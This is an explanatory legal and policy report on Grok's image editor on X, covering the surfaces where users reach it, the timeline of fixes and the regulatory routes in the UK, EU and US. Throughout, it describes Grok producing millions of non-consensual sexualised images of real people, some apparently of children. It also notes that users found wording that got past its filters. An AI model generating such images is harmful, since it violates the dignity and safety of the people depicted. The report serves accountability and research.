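# Enforcing rules against AI features built into communication platforms

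## How AI features are built into communication services

Many social networks and messaging apps now include AI features, which are functions within a larger service that run on an AI model, such as a chatbot that answers inside a conversation, a button that edits a photograph, or a system that ranks the posts in a feed. Regulators and courts have more difficulty acting against a harmful AI feature than a harmful standalone program, because a feature inside a social network shares an app, an address and a set of accounts with a service that millions of people use to talk, organise and follow the news. If they force a standalone program off the market, its users lose only that program, but shutting off a feature by force can mean shutting off the whole service.

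The main case so far is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and in particular the image editor that appeared on Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025. Within days, people were using it to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, into pictures of them undressed or in sexual poses. Meta has also built its assistant, Meta AI, into the messaging app WhatsApp.

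### Where users meet Grok

Bundling an AI feature means supplying it as part of a service, so that people get it whether or not they asked for it. What makes a feature bundled is its placement and default settings, and the model may be the same one that runs behind a separate website. People can often reach the model in several places, each called a surface.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) gives the clearest description of where users can access Grok. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, brought the case against xAI and two X companies.

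| Surface | How a user reaches it |
| --- | --- |
| Grok-in-X | A chat page within X |
| The @grok account | By addressing the account in a post on X, where Grok replies |
| "Edit image with Grok" | A button on images in X, which sends the user to the Grok app or website |
| grok.com | Any web browser, without going through X |
| The standalone app | A download for iPhone or Android |

The Grok app and website offer a "Share on X" button, so users can take a photograph from X, alter it in Grok and post it back to X in a few clicks. The court remarked on how easily users "switch between X and Grok when viewing, editing, generating and sharing images". The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts three variants of Grok, while the table lists five. The number depends on whether one counts legal offerings or buttons, but either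 way Grok has several versions that cannot all be turned off with a single switch.

The editor was on for everyone at launch. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), an edit icon appeared when a user hovered over an image on X. The user then typed the change into a text box, and Grok returned the result in seconds. The person in the picture got no notice, and there was no way to opt out. Some users suggested uploading pictures as GIFs, where the button did not appear, though this reduced image quality. Three months later, the Amsterdam court described a button that sends the user to Grok's own app or website, so either X had changed the design or the two accounts describe different routes. The difference bears on which company is doing the editing.

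Grok started out as a general-purpose assistant. The law firm CMS observes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* (2026) that X gave it a much wider audience by embedding a version of the model in the platform. This also made abuse easier. Someone who wanted a fake nude of a colleague used to need a photograph, a tool that would process it and somewhere to publish the result, but on X all three were a click or two apart.

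### The Grok episode

The launch and the companies' successive fixes fell within four weeks:

- 25 December 2025: Musk invited X users to try Grok's image editing. The Amsterdam court dates the announcement to "on or around 29 December", which is also the day on which the best-known count of the images begins.
- 4 January 2026: xAI, by its lawyers' later account, strengthened the filters that stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children.
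- 9 January: X limited image generation to paying users. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics found the step "insulting" and "not effective".
- 14 January: X announced measures to stop the @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), xAI also promised a geoblock, meaning a restriction that the company itself applies to users who appear to be in a given country, for places where such images are illegal.
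- 20 January: by this date, the lawyers said, xAI had put stricter safeguards on images of real people in revealing attire into effect worldwide.

A conservative review by The New York Times (2026) estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, projected from a sample covering eleven days that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

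The companies added safeguards to different versions of Grok at different times. Their lawyers told the court that the subscription requirement applied to the @grok account. The announcement of 14 January applied to the same account. The safeguards of 20 January also covered Grok-in-X and grok.com, but the court could not see why they apparently left out the standalone app. In March, Offlimits wrote that it could still make illegal images with both free and paid Grok accounts.

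Governments acted before the last of these steps. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) covers reactions in eleven jurisdictions up to the middle of that month. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. India's IT ministry demanded a report on corrective action and was not fully satisfied with the first answer. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry into X to include xAI. Italy's data protection authority warned that making "undressed" deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of real people could in some cases be a crime (Carrier Management, 2026). On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country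 to block Grok, and Malaysia restricted access a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks.

Officials' views differed. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, put the responsibility on the users who asked for the images, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada was not considering a ban on X. In the United States, no federal regulator had responded officially by mid-January, although California's attorney general had opened an investigation.

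The formal cases have moved much more slowly than the feature did. On 26 January the European Commission announced an inquiry, under the EU's main law on online platforms, into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That inquiry was still open when Vergnolle wrote in early December. The British regulator, Ofcom, narrowed its own case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and had yet to issue even a provisional decision (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Offlimits went to court because it found the regulators too slow. On 26 March it won what Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) calls the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such material.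 Two US state attorneys general filed further lawsuits on 23 November (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first days of December.

### Why people cannot simply leave

A social network, messaging app or similar service might be called an essential communication service if many people depend on it for speech and information and cannot easily replace it. The argument that anyone who dislikes X can go elsewhere, and that a regulator can treat it as one website among many, fits such a service poorly. "Essential communication service" is a description, not a legal category. The nearest label in EU law is "very large online platform", which is based on size, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. X has that label, though its size only suggests that people depend on it and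 does not prove it.

People stay on a service mainly because of the network effect, which makes the service more useful to each user as more people join. A cartoonist with ten thousand followers on X may find better tools and more polite users on a rival network, but would bring only the followers who also moved, possibly none. Each follower faces the same problem, so a group that would be happier elsewhere can stay for years because nobody gains by moving first. Messaging apps can be even harder to leave, since one relative or colleague who refuses to switch is enough to keep the whole group there.

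Artists' responses to X's AI image editor offer a small test of whether users can leave the platform. Creative Bloq's *Controversial new AI image editor has artists deserting X again* recalls that many artists left a couple of years earlier because of the bots, conspiracy theories and hate speech that followed the rebranding of Twitter. The edit button then prompted some of those who had stayed to leave. One user announced on X, where their audience was, that they would now post their cartoons and a daily German word on Bluesky, a rival network. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one profession. It shows that X is not irreplaceable for everyone, but that people leave late and unevenly, and lose readers when they do.

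Public bodies and politicians use the platform too. Ofcom used a post on X to announce its first contact with the company over Grok. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called there for a state investigation, and X published its notice of 14 January there. The Brazilian congresswoman Erika Hilton wrote on X that it must be disabled throughout the country until the authorities had investigated. People without accounts hear of such posts through journalists but cannot reply to them.

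Leaving X also does little to protect the people in the pictures, because the editor worked on any image on X, whoever had posted it. A woman who closes her account has no say over photographs of her that friends, employers or newspapers have posted there, and anyone who has saved one can still upload it to grok.com or the app.

### Narrow and broad remedies

An authority that wants to stop the images can issue a feature-level order, which requires the company to disable, change or withhold one function while the rest of the service keeps running. Such an order restricts very little lawful speech, but it is prone to underblocking, where the function stays available despite the order. The company may fix one part of the service and neglect another, or users may find wording that gets past a filter. X's voluntary limits failed in this way. In an article of 16 January that Offlimits put before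 the Amsterdam court, The Guardian described making videos that stripped real, fully clothed women down to bikinis, and posting such material on X with no sign of moderation. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters in October, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users had stated that the subjects did not consent, though it does not identify the tester or give the date.

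Blocking X altogether would cut off Grok everywhere it appears on the platform. It would also silence X users who have never used Grok, which is overblocking, the loss of lawful content or services that the order did not target. Grok.com and the standalone app would keep running, so a block on X alone could be both too broad and too narrow. Ofcom calls blocking "a significant regulatory intervention" because of its effect on the availability of services and information. The pressure on X has also drawn political opposition. Musk denounced it as censorship, and the US State Department, according to Lawfare, warned the UK that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". The complaint is harder to discount when made on behalf of the artists and officials who post on X than when it comes from the platform's owner.

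Between these two lies a range of steps, set out here roughly from mild to severe:

- a request to the company, or a letter with a deadline, like Ofcom's of 5 January;
- a formal investigation, with powers to demand evidence;
- a feature-level order, which may be an interim measure, meaning a temporary order that a court or regulator makes before its final decision;
- a fine, or a periodic penalty that falls due for each day the company disobeys;
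- pressure through other businesses, such as app stores, payment providers or advertisers that withdraw their services;
- a blocking order, which makes internet providers or others stop people in a country from reaching the service.

Authorities do not always follow the list in order. Indonesia went almost straight to blocking Grok, though not X, while Ofcom spent most of the year on its investigation.

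Many legal systems require an authority's restrictions to be proportionate. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, no milder measure may be enough to achieve that aim, and the harm to rights must not outweigh the benefits. British courts may order a block only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm". Malaysia's communications regulator also called its restriction on Grok "proportionate", but imposed it while its legal process was still under way, so the label alone does little to show that a restriction meets the test.

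In the Grok case, hardly anyone disputes the aim of stopping non-consensual nudity and child abuse images, and xAI and X told the Amsterdam court that they shared it. The dispute is over whether particular measures are necessary and how much harm they would do. A national block on X is hard to justify while an order against the image editor might still work. A block becomes easier to justify each time the company evades or ignores such an order, but the lawful speech it would silence still matters just as much.

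## Finding the responsible company and the law that reaches it

An authority that wants the image editor changed must first name a company and a duty it has broken. The Grok case involves at least two companies. X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), based in Ireland, runs X for people in the UK and the EU. xAI, in the United States, runs the Grok website and app. xAI bought X in March 2025, so both belong to one corporate group, but under most of the relevant laws, a company's duties depend mainly on what it does rather than who owns it.

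Each law also defines the responsible party differently. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on the provider of a service where people see other users' posts. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Under data protection law, the responsible party is the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data. In the United States, responsibility depends heavily on who created the content.

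| Surface | Operating company | Law | Authority | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok inside X, UK | XIUC | Online Safety Act, illegal content duties | Ofcom | Demand information, fine, apply to a court |
| grok.com and the app, UK | xAI | Online Safety Act, age checks for pornography | Ofcom | The same, but only over children's access |
| All surfaces, UK | XIUC and xAI | Data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office | Investigate, order changes, fine |
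| Grok inside X, EU | XIUC | Digital Services Act | European Commission | Demand information, order interim measures, fine |
| All surfaces, EU | xAI, and X companies that share its role | AI Act | AI Office of the Commission | Inspect, order corrections, fine |
| Grok inside X, EU | XIUC | General Data Protection Regulation | Irish Data Protection Commission | Order changes to data use or prohibit it, fine |
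| Posts on X, US | X Corp. | Take It Down Act | Federal Trade Commission | Enforce removal within 48 hours |
| All surfaces, US | xAI and X Corp. | State consumer and privacy laws | State attorneys general | Sue |

The "Edit image with Grok" button shows how awkward the division between XIUC and xAI can be. A user in Leeds could find a photograph on X, which XIUC provides, press the button, use xAI's website to digitally undress the person in it, and post the result back to X. Ofcom has much weaker powers over xAI's service, where the undressing happens.

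### The United Kingdom: Ofcom can reach X but not the maker

The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is clearly covered. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why its investigation did not go beyond X. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

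A chatbot that fails one of them comes under the Act, but much of what it produces may still fall outside it. If the chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, the Act generally covers that image only when it is pornographic or when users can share it with other users of the chatbot. For pornographic images, the provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children out. So Ofcom could investigate whether a fourteen-year-old was able to reach pornography on grok.com, but not whether the site had digitally undressed a real woman at an adult's request.

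Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering an investigation into its age checks. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulatory decisions, therefore went a little too far in recording the statement as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

The gap extends beyond Grok. Suppose someone asks Meta AI for a picture in a private WhatsApp chat, and the assistant does not search the web. WhatsApp is a regulated service, but the picture is not regulated user content until that person forwards it to someone else. The main duties therefore begin too late when the picture itself is the harm, as it is for a woman whose colleague keeps a fake nude of her on his phone.

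Other British laws partly fill this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies both developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Criminal law already prohibited sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, and on 6 February 2026 it also became an offence to create or request such an image. The new offence applies directly to the person who types the instruction, but it came into force after the worst weeks of the Grok episode.

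Parliament went further in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which creates a nudification offence aimed at people who make or supply tools for producing fake intimate images, and gives ministers powers to bring AI chatbots further under online safety law. Police and prosecutors enforce the offence, which fits a dedicated undressing app much better than a general image editor with many harmless uses. The chatbot powers probably matter more for Grok, since ministers could use them to cover what a chatbot produces in a private session. But Ofcom has nothing new to enforce until ministers use those powers to make regulations. Neither change applies to what Grok produced in January.

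### What became of Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom opened its case against XIUC on 12 January to determine whether the company had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, taken proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and removed it quickly. It asked similar questions about children's exposure to pornography. The Act requires a provider to do a new risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, and an image editor that appears on every photograph looks like such a change.

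In the following week, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. On 17 February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. Digital Policy Alert also lists commitments from X that Ofcom accepted on 15 May, but these concern hate and terrorist content and did not settle the Grok case.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation, dropping the child-protection duties without making any finding on them. It had found that users who had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict, and XIUC had fixed the fault at once. Ofcom said the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that had led it to investigate.

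The narrowed Grok case therefore still covers the duties that were always central to it: those on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and those on complaints and reporting. The slow pace is a better ground for criticism than the narrowing. Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months, and eight months later it was still gathering evidence on whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that XIUC had broken the law. It has announced no decision since, and the case remains open. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

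Some of the delay is procedural. Ofcom has to issue a provisional notice with its evidence and let the company answer in full before making a final decision. A decision that skipped those steps would probably not survive an appeal, but the company faces no finding while they are under way.

### The European Union: a duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission act without establishing who made a given picture. Its heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and concern the risks of a service as a whole. Article 34 requires a VLOP to identify, analyse and assess "systemic" risks arising from the design, functioning or use of its service. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment every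 year, and also before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which may mean redesigning a feature.

The proceedings the European Commission opened on 26 January follow this structure. They cover whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a separate risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them. The same decision extended a December 2023 inquiry into how X manages the risks of the systems that recommend posts to users.

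A breach of the duty to report before launch could be the easiest part to prove, because a regulator can check whether the company sent a report before launching the function. Arguments over whether safeguards were "effective" could be long and involve filters and test results. X could still argue that Grok's functions had no critical impact on its risks, though that would be hard to defend after the events of January.

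Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its dissemination as a "low risk item". The reports alone cannot show that X failed to assess the image editor, which appeared only in December 2025. But Grok had been available as a chatbot on X for about two years by then, so timing does not easily explain the omission.

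X might defend the omission by arguing that Grok belongs to xAI and is not part of the platform. Vergnolle, who traced the legal and technical links between the services, concludes that each variant of Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define "related system" clearly, because a platform that can decide this for itself can leave its most dangerous feature out of its risk report. Vergnolle's reading is persuasive when a user opens Grok from within X. It is less certain when someone goes directly to grok.com and never posts the result, since a website does not become a VLOP just because its owner also owns one.

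The Commission has yet to reach a decision in the Grok proceedings, but it can order interim measures while they continue.

### The AI Act ban and who enforces it

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also regulated the tool itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent, and the second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

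A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market whose purpose is to make this material. The ban also covers general-purpose systems, which is the part that matters for Grok. Such a system is banned if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

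The regulation's explanatory recitals give examples of such safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. To win, an enforcer therefore has to show that people can get such images repeatedly, not just once, and that better protection was reasonable. After the first weeks of January, xAI could hardly have called the misuse unforeseeable, so a future case would depend mainly on the quality of its safeguards.

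The ban leaves out many images of the kind that made Grok notorious. It covers images of exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but the recitals expressly exclude realistic, partially nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A fake of a real woman in an ordinary bikini would usually be lawful under this rule, however humiliating she found it. Lawmakers limited the ban this way to keep the restriction on expression narrow and to allow uses such as virtual try-on apps. Someone harmed by a bikini image has to rely on other laws, including national remedies for image, privacy and dignity, which the regulation leaves intact. Offlimits obtained its order against xAI and X from a national court in Amsterdam.

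National authorities normally enforce the AI Act, but the amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a VLOP. With some exceptions, the AI Office also has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. Grok inside X falls under the first rule. The standalone app and website should fall under the second, since xAI makes both the model and the product. The AI Office can therefore deal with Grok in all three places, which Ofcom cannot do in Britain.

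References to the AI Office in the AI Act mean the Commission, according to a provision in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The office's powers began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. They allow the office to demand access to a system and explanations of how it works, inspect company premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and order corrections.

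Two procedural rules could slow a case down. First, a case about a system inside a VLOP starts with the platform's own risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit under the DSA, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. These documents are of little use if X's assessments leave out Grok. Second, the Commission may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so it may have to ask X again for documents it already holds.

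A national regulator that suspects Grok of breaking the ban can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is a long wait when abuse is moving fast, though the office may act sooner or on its own initiative.

Early news about enforcement mostly concerned products other than Grok. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. These are serious problems for enforcement against small, dedicated undressing sites, which national authorities will usually have to pursue. They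 reveal little about enforcement against Grok, because the Commission can act against it without a Belgian authority. The reports also came only one or two days after the ban began, which was too soon to judge it.

### Personal data and the Russmedia judgment

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and so is a fake made from it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies to bikini images as well as nudes, and to the making of a picture as well as its publication. This makes it the broadest of the EU routes, but it is difficult to decide who the controller is.

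More than one company can be a controller. xAI decides how Grok learns from images and what it does with a submitted photograph. XIUC decides to offer Grok inside X and runs the service that distributes the results. If they decide together on the purposes and means of an operation, they are joint controllers of it, and a person whose picture they used can bring a claim against either. An enforcer has to examine each operation separately (training, editing, publishing, recommending), because a company may control one but not another.

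On 2 December 2025, three weeks before the editor's launch, the Court of Justice of the European Union issued a judgment, *Russmedia*, that makes it harder for a platform to claim it is only a host. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The website removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it.

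The Court held that the website's operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, even though a user had written it. The operator published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms of use gave it wide rights to reuse them. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, check whether the advertiser was the person shown, and, if not, refuse to publish without that person's explicit consent. It also had to take security measures against copying. The EU's liability exemption for companies that host other people's content did not relieve it of these duties.

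The reasoning applies strongly to X, which also publishes users' material for commercial purposes under broad terms of use. With Grok, the group's own software generates the image. If a website that only displayed a stranger's advertisement is a controller, a company that generates the image on request has a weaker argument that it is not one.

It is still uncertain whether the reasoning in *Russmedia*, which concerned a classified site, extends to X. A classified site handles far fewer items than a social network, and its advertisements follow fixed forms. Requiring X to check every post for sensitive data and confirm the consent of everyone in it before publication would restrict lawful users far more than requiring it to fix the image editor. A court could avoid this by applying *Russmedia* strictly to the editor, where the company already processes each request before producing anything,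 and more cautiously to ordinary posts.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on XIUC because the company has its main EU base in Ireland. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into XIUC over the apparent creation and publication on X of non-consensual intimate or sexualised images made with Grok. Another inquiry, opened in April 2025, concerns the use of public posts from people in the EU to train Grok. If xAI is the controller for the standalone service and has no establishment in the EU, the rule that gives one national authority the lead does not apply, and each country's data protection authority can act for people on its own territory. This avoids delays at a single regulator in Dublin but exposes xAI to several inquiries into the same software.

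### The United States: removal duties and Section 230

No American regulator supervises online services generally, as Ofcom does, so enforcement depends on narrower laws. The most direct is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. This includes AI-made "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enforces the removal duty.

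The Act suits X as a place where people post, but it suits Grok rather badly as a tool because it penalises publishing an image but not making one. A website where one person privately generates pictures may not count as a covered platform, since the definition centres on services that provide a forum for user content. The duty to remove images began four months after the January episode, and it depends on each victim finding the picture and asking for its removal. Like the EU's ban, the Act does not cover a typical bikini image.

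State attorneys general have more latitude because they can sue under state laws on consumer protection, privacy and intimate images, as the two who brought cases against Musk's companies in November did. But they also face the main defence available to American platforms, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". In practice, this blocks most state-law claims against a platform over its users' posts. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law.

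The main question is whether a picture from Grok comes from "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A platform can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that Grok is a neutral tool that carried out the instruction. Courts have long protected services that only gave users forms to fill in and menus to choose from.

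The opposing argument is that the user supplied a picture of a clothed woman and a written prompt, but the model added the nudity that makes the image unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a site loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the protection, though his remark is not binding.

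A plaintiff can also try to avoid the question by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of the messaging app Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The appeals court let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's duty as a product maker and did not depend on anything a user had published. A claim that xAI released an image editor without ordinary safeguards is similar. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

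If the courts accept these arguments, an American state would have a better chance against xAI for making the pictures than against X for hosting them. The British gap is roughly the reverse, since Ofcom can pursue X for hosting the pictures but not xAI for making them in a private session.

### Are the users responsible instead?

One objection to all these routes is that the wrongdoer is the person who asked for the picture. O'Donovan, the Irish minister, took this view in January, and there is a reasonable case for it. The user chose the victim, uploaded or selected the photograph, wrote the instruction and often posted the result. Nobody prosecutes the maker of a camera or of Photoshop for what a customer does with it. A toolmaker held liable for every misuse could also start refusing lawful requests, including those for satire, medical images and art. Criminal law already covers many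 of these users. In Britain, even requesting such an image is now an offence.

xAI has more control over what Grok produces than Adobe has over what customers make with Photoshop. Adobe sells an editor that the customer operates, and using it to undress someone convincingly takes skill and time. xAI runs Grok on its own servers, receives each request before the image is made, and can refuse it. When xAI tightened the filters in January, it showed that it could change what users were able to make. It is more like a photo shop that fills in the missing parts of customers' pictures on request and displays the results publicly.

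Even the conservative estimate for those weeks was 1.8 million sexualised images of women. No police force could also trace and prosecute that many requests, many of them from anonymous accounts in other countries. Changing one filter can prevent more of them than years of prosecutions. Vergnolle adds that internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. If those figures are right, the company had done little to prepare for easily predictable misuse.

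The law can reach both the provider and the private user. Under the AI Act's definitions, as given in Osborne Clarke's text, someone who uses an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a "deployer" and has no duties under the Act. The ban therefore falls mainly on the provider, while criminal law covers the private user. Similarly, the GDPR exempts purely household activities, but not the company that supplies the means of processing the data.

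The objection does limit what the toolmaker owes. No filter stops every request, and a provider that has installed good safeguards, watches for abuse and repairs weaknesses should not be liable just because one determined person got through. The AI Act's test of "reasonable and adequate" measures allows for this. Responsibility shifts further towards the user when someone downloads an open model, removes its protections and runs it on a private computer, where the original developer cannot see or refuse requests. Grok's users in January did not need to do any of this, because the editor was on by default and a short instruction was enough.

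## Measuring the harm and testing the fix

To use most of these laws against X or xAI, an enforcer needs evidence of how much harmful material Grok produces and whether the companies' safeguards reduce it. Researchers can collect images that Grok has already posted and count the harmful ones, but this shows the scale of the problem only where outsiders can see the output. They can also send Grok their own requests and record the results. These tests work even where Grok's output is normally private, but they show only what Grok will produce, not how often people ask for it.

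Ofcom began with very little information of either kind. In October, its chair, Ian Cheshire, was asked about the regulator's work and brought up the question of what Grok had actually done. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know," he said (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The early figures came from a campaign group, a newspaper and a research organisation, all working from public posts.

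### The three-million estimate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed someone in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the images and estimated people's ages, and the researchers then checked all the images of children by hand.

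The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, in which 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled pictures were sexualised and 101 of those probably showed children. The full total was about 4.62 million images, or 231 for every picture in the sample. Multiplying the sample counts by 231 gives about three million sexualised images, including about 23,300 that probably showed children.

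With only 101 pictures, chance noticeably affects the estimate. For rare events like these, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, here about 10. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 81 to 121 pictures. Multiplying by 231 gives about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The estimate quoted in the Amsterdam judgment, 23,338, is far more precise than the sample allows, but even the low end of the range is a very large number of sexualised pictures of children to post in eleven days.

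The estimate of three million sexualised pictures has a sampling error of only about 31,000 either way, but mistakes by the model matter much more. Red Hot Cyber gives the model's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged pictures that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised pictures that the model flagged. If that score applies to the sexualised category, the true total could be anywhere between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, depending on whether the model flagged too many or too few. The figure for children is more likely to be too low than too high, because the hand check removed adults whom the model had mistaken for children but could not recover children mistaken for adults.

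CCDH's estimate of three million is a count of sexualized images, not of victims or illegal images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not take users' prompts into account, so it could not separate edited photographs of real women from pictures that Grok had invented from text. An image of a woman in a swimsuit counts the same whether she asked for it or a colleague did. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, provides some indirect evidence on consent. When people called on @grok in a reply, they did so under somebody else's post 97.5% of the time. That figure covers questions as well as image requests, but it makes it hard to believe that most users were editing pictures of themselves.

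The sample also excludes anything that people generated on grok.com or in the app and kept private. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the analysis covered only images shared publicly on X. CCDH counted about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children separately.

The worst material may well have been outside what CCDH could see. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies child abuse images for the British authorities, had found sexualised and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. The foundation classed those images as clearly illegal, but as of 8 January it had found nothing from Grok on X that it put in the same class. A prosecutor could not treat CCDH's 23,000 as a count of criminal images,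 because a picture of a child in swimwear can meet CCDH's definition without meeting the legal one.

Other researchers counted different things and got different shares. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand.

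| Estimate | Images examined | Posted | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual situation or revealing clothing | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports a further estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, as high as 85%. The 41% figure leaves out men, which explains some of the gap between it and the 65% figure. The figures for children are further apart. Bouchaud manually identified 30 pictures of apparent minors in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the collection, while CCDH's figure was 0.5%. CCDH's is the better estimate for the peak, because most of the period Bouchaud studied fell before the surge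 in requests and Bouchaud did not present the collection as representative.

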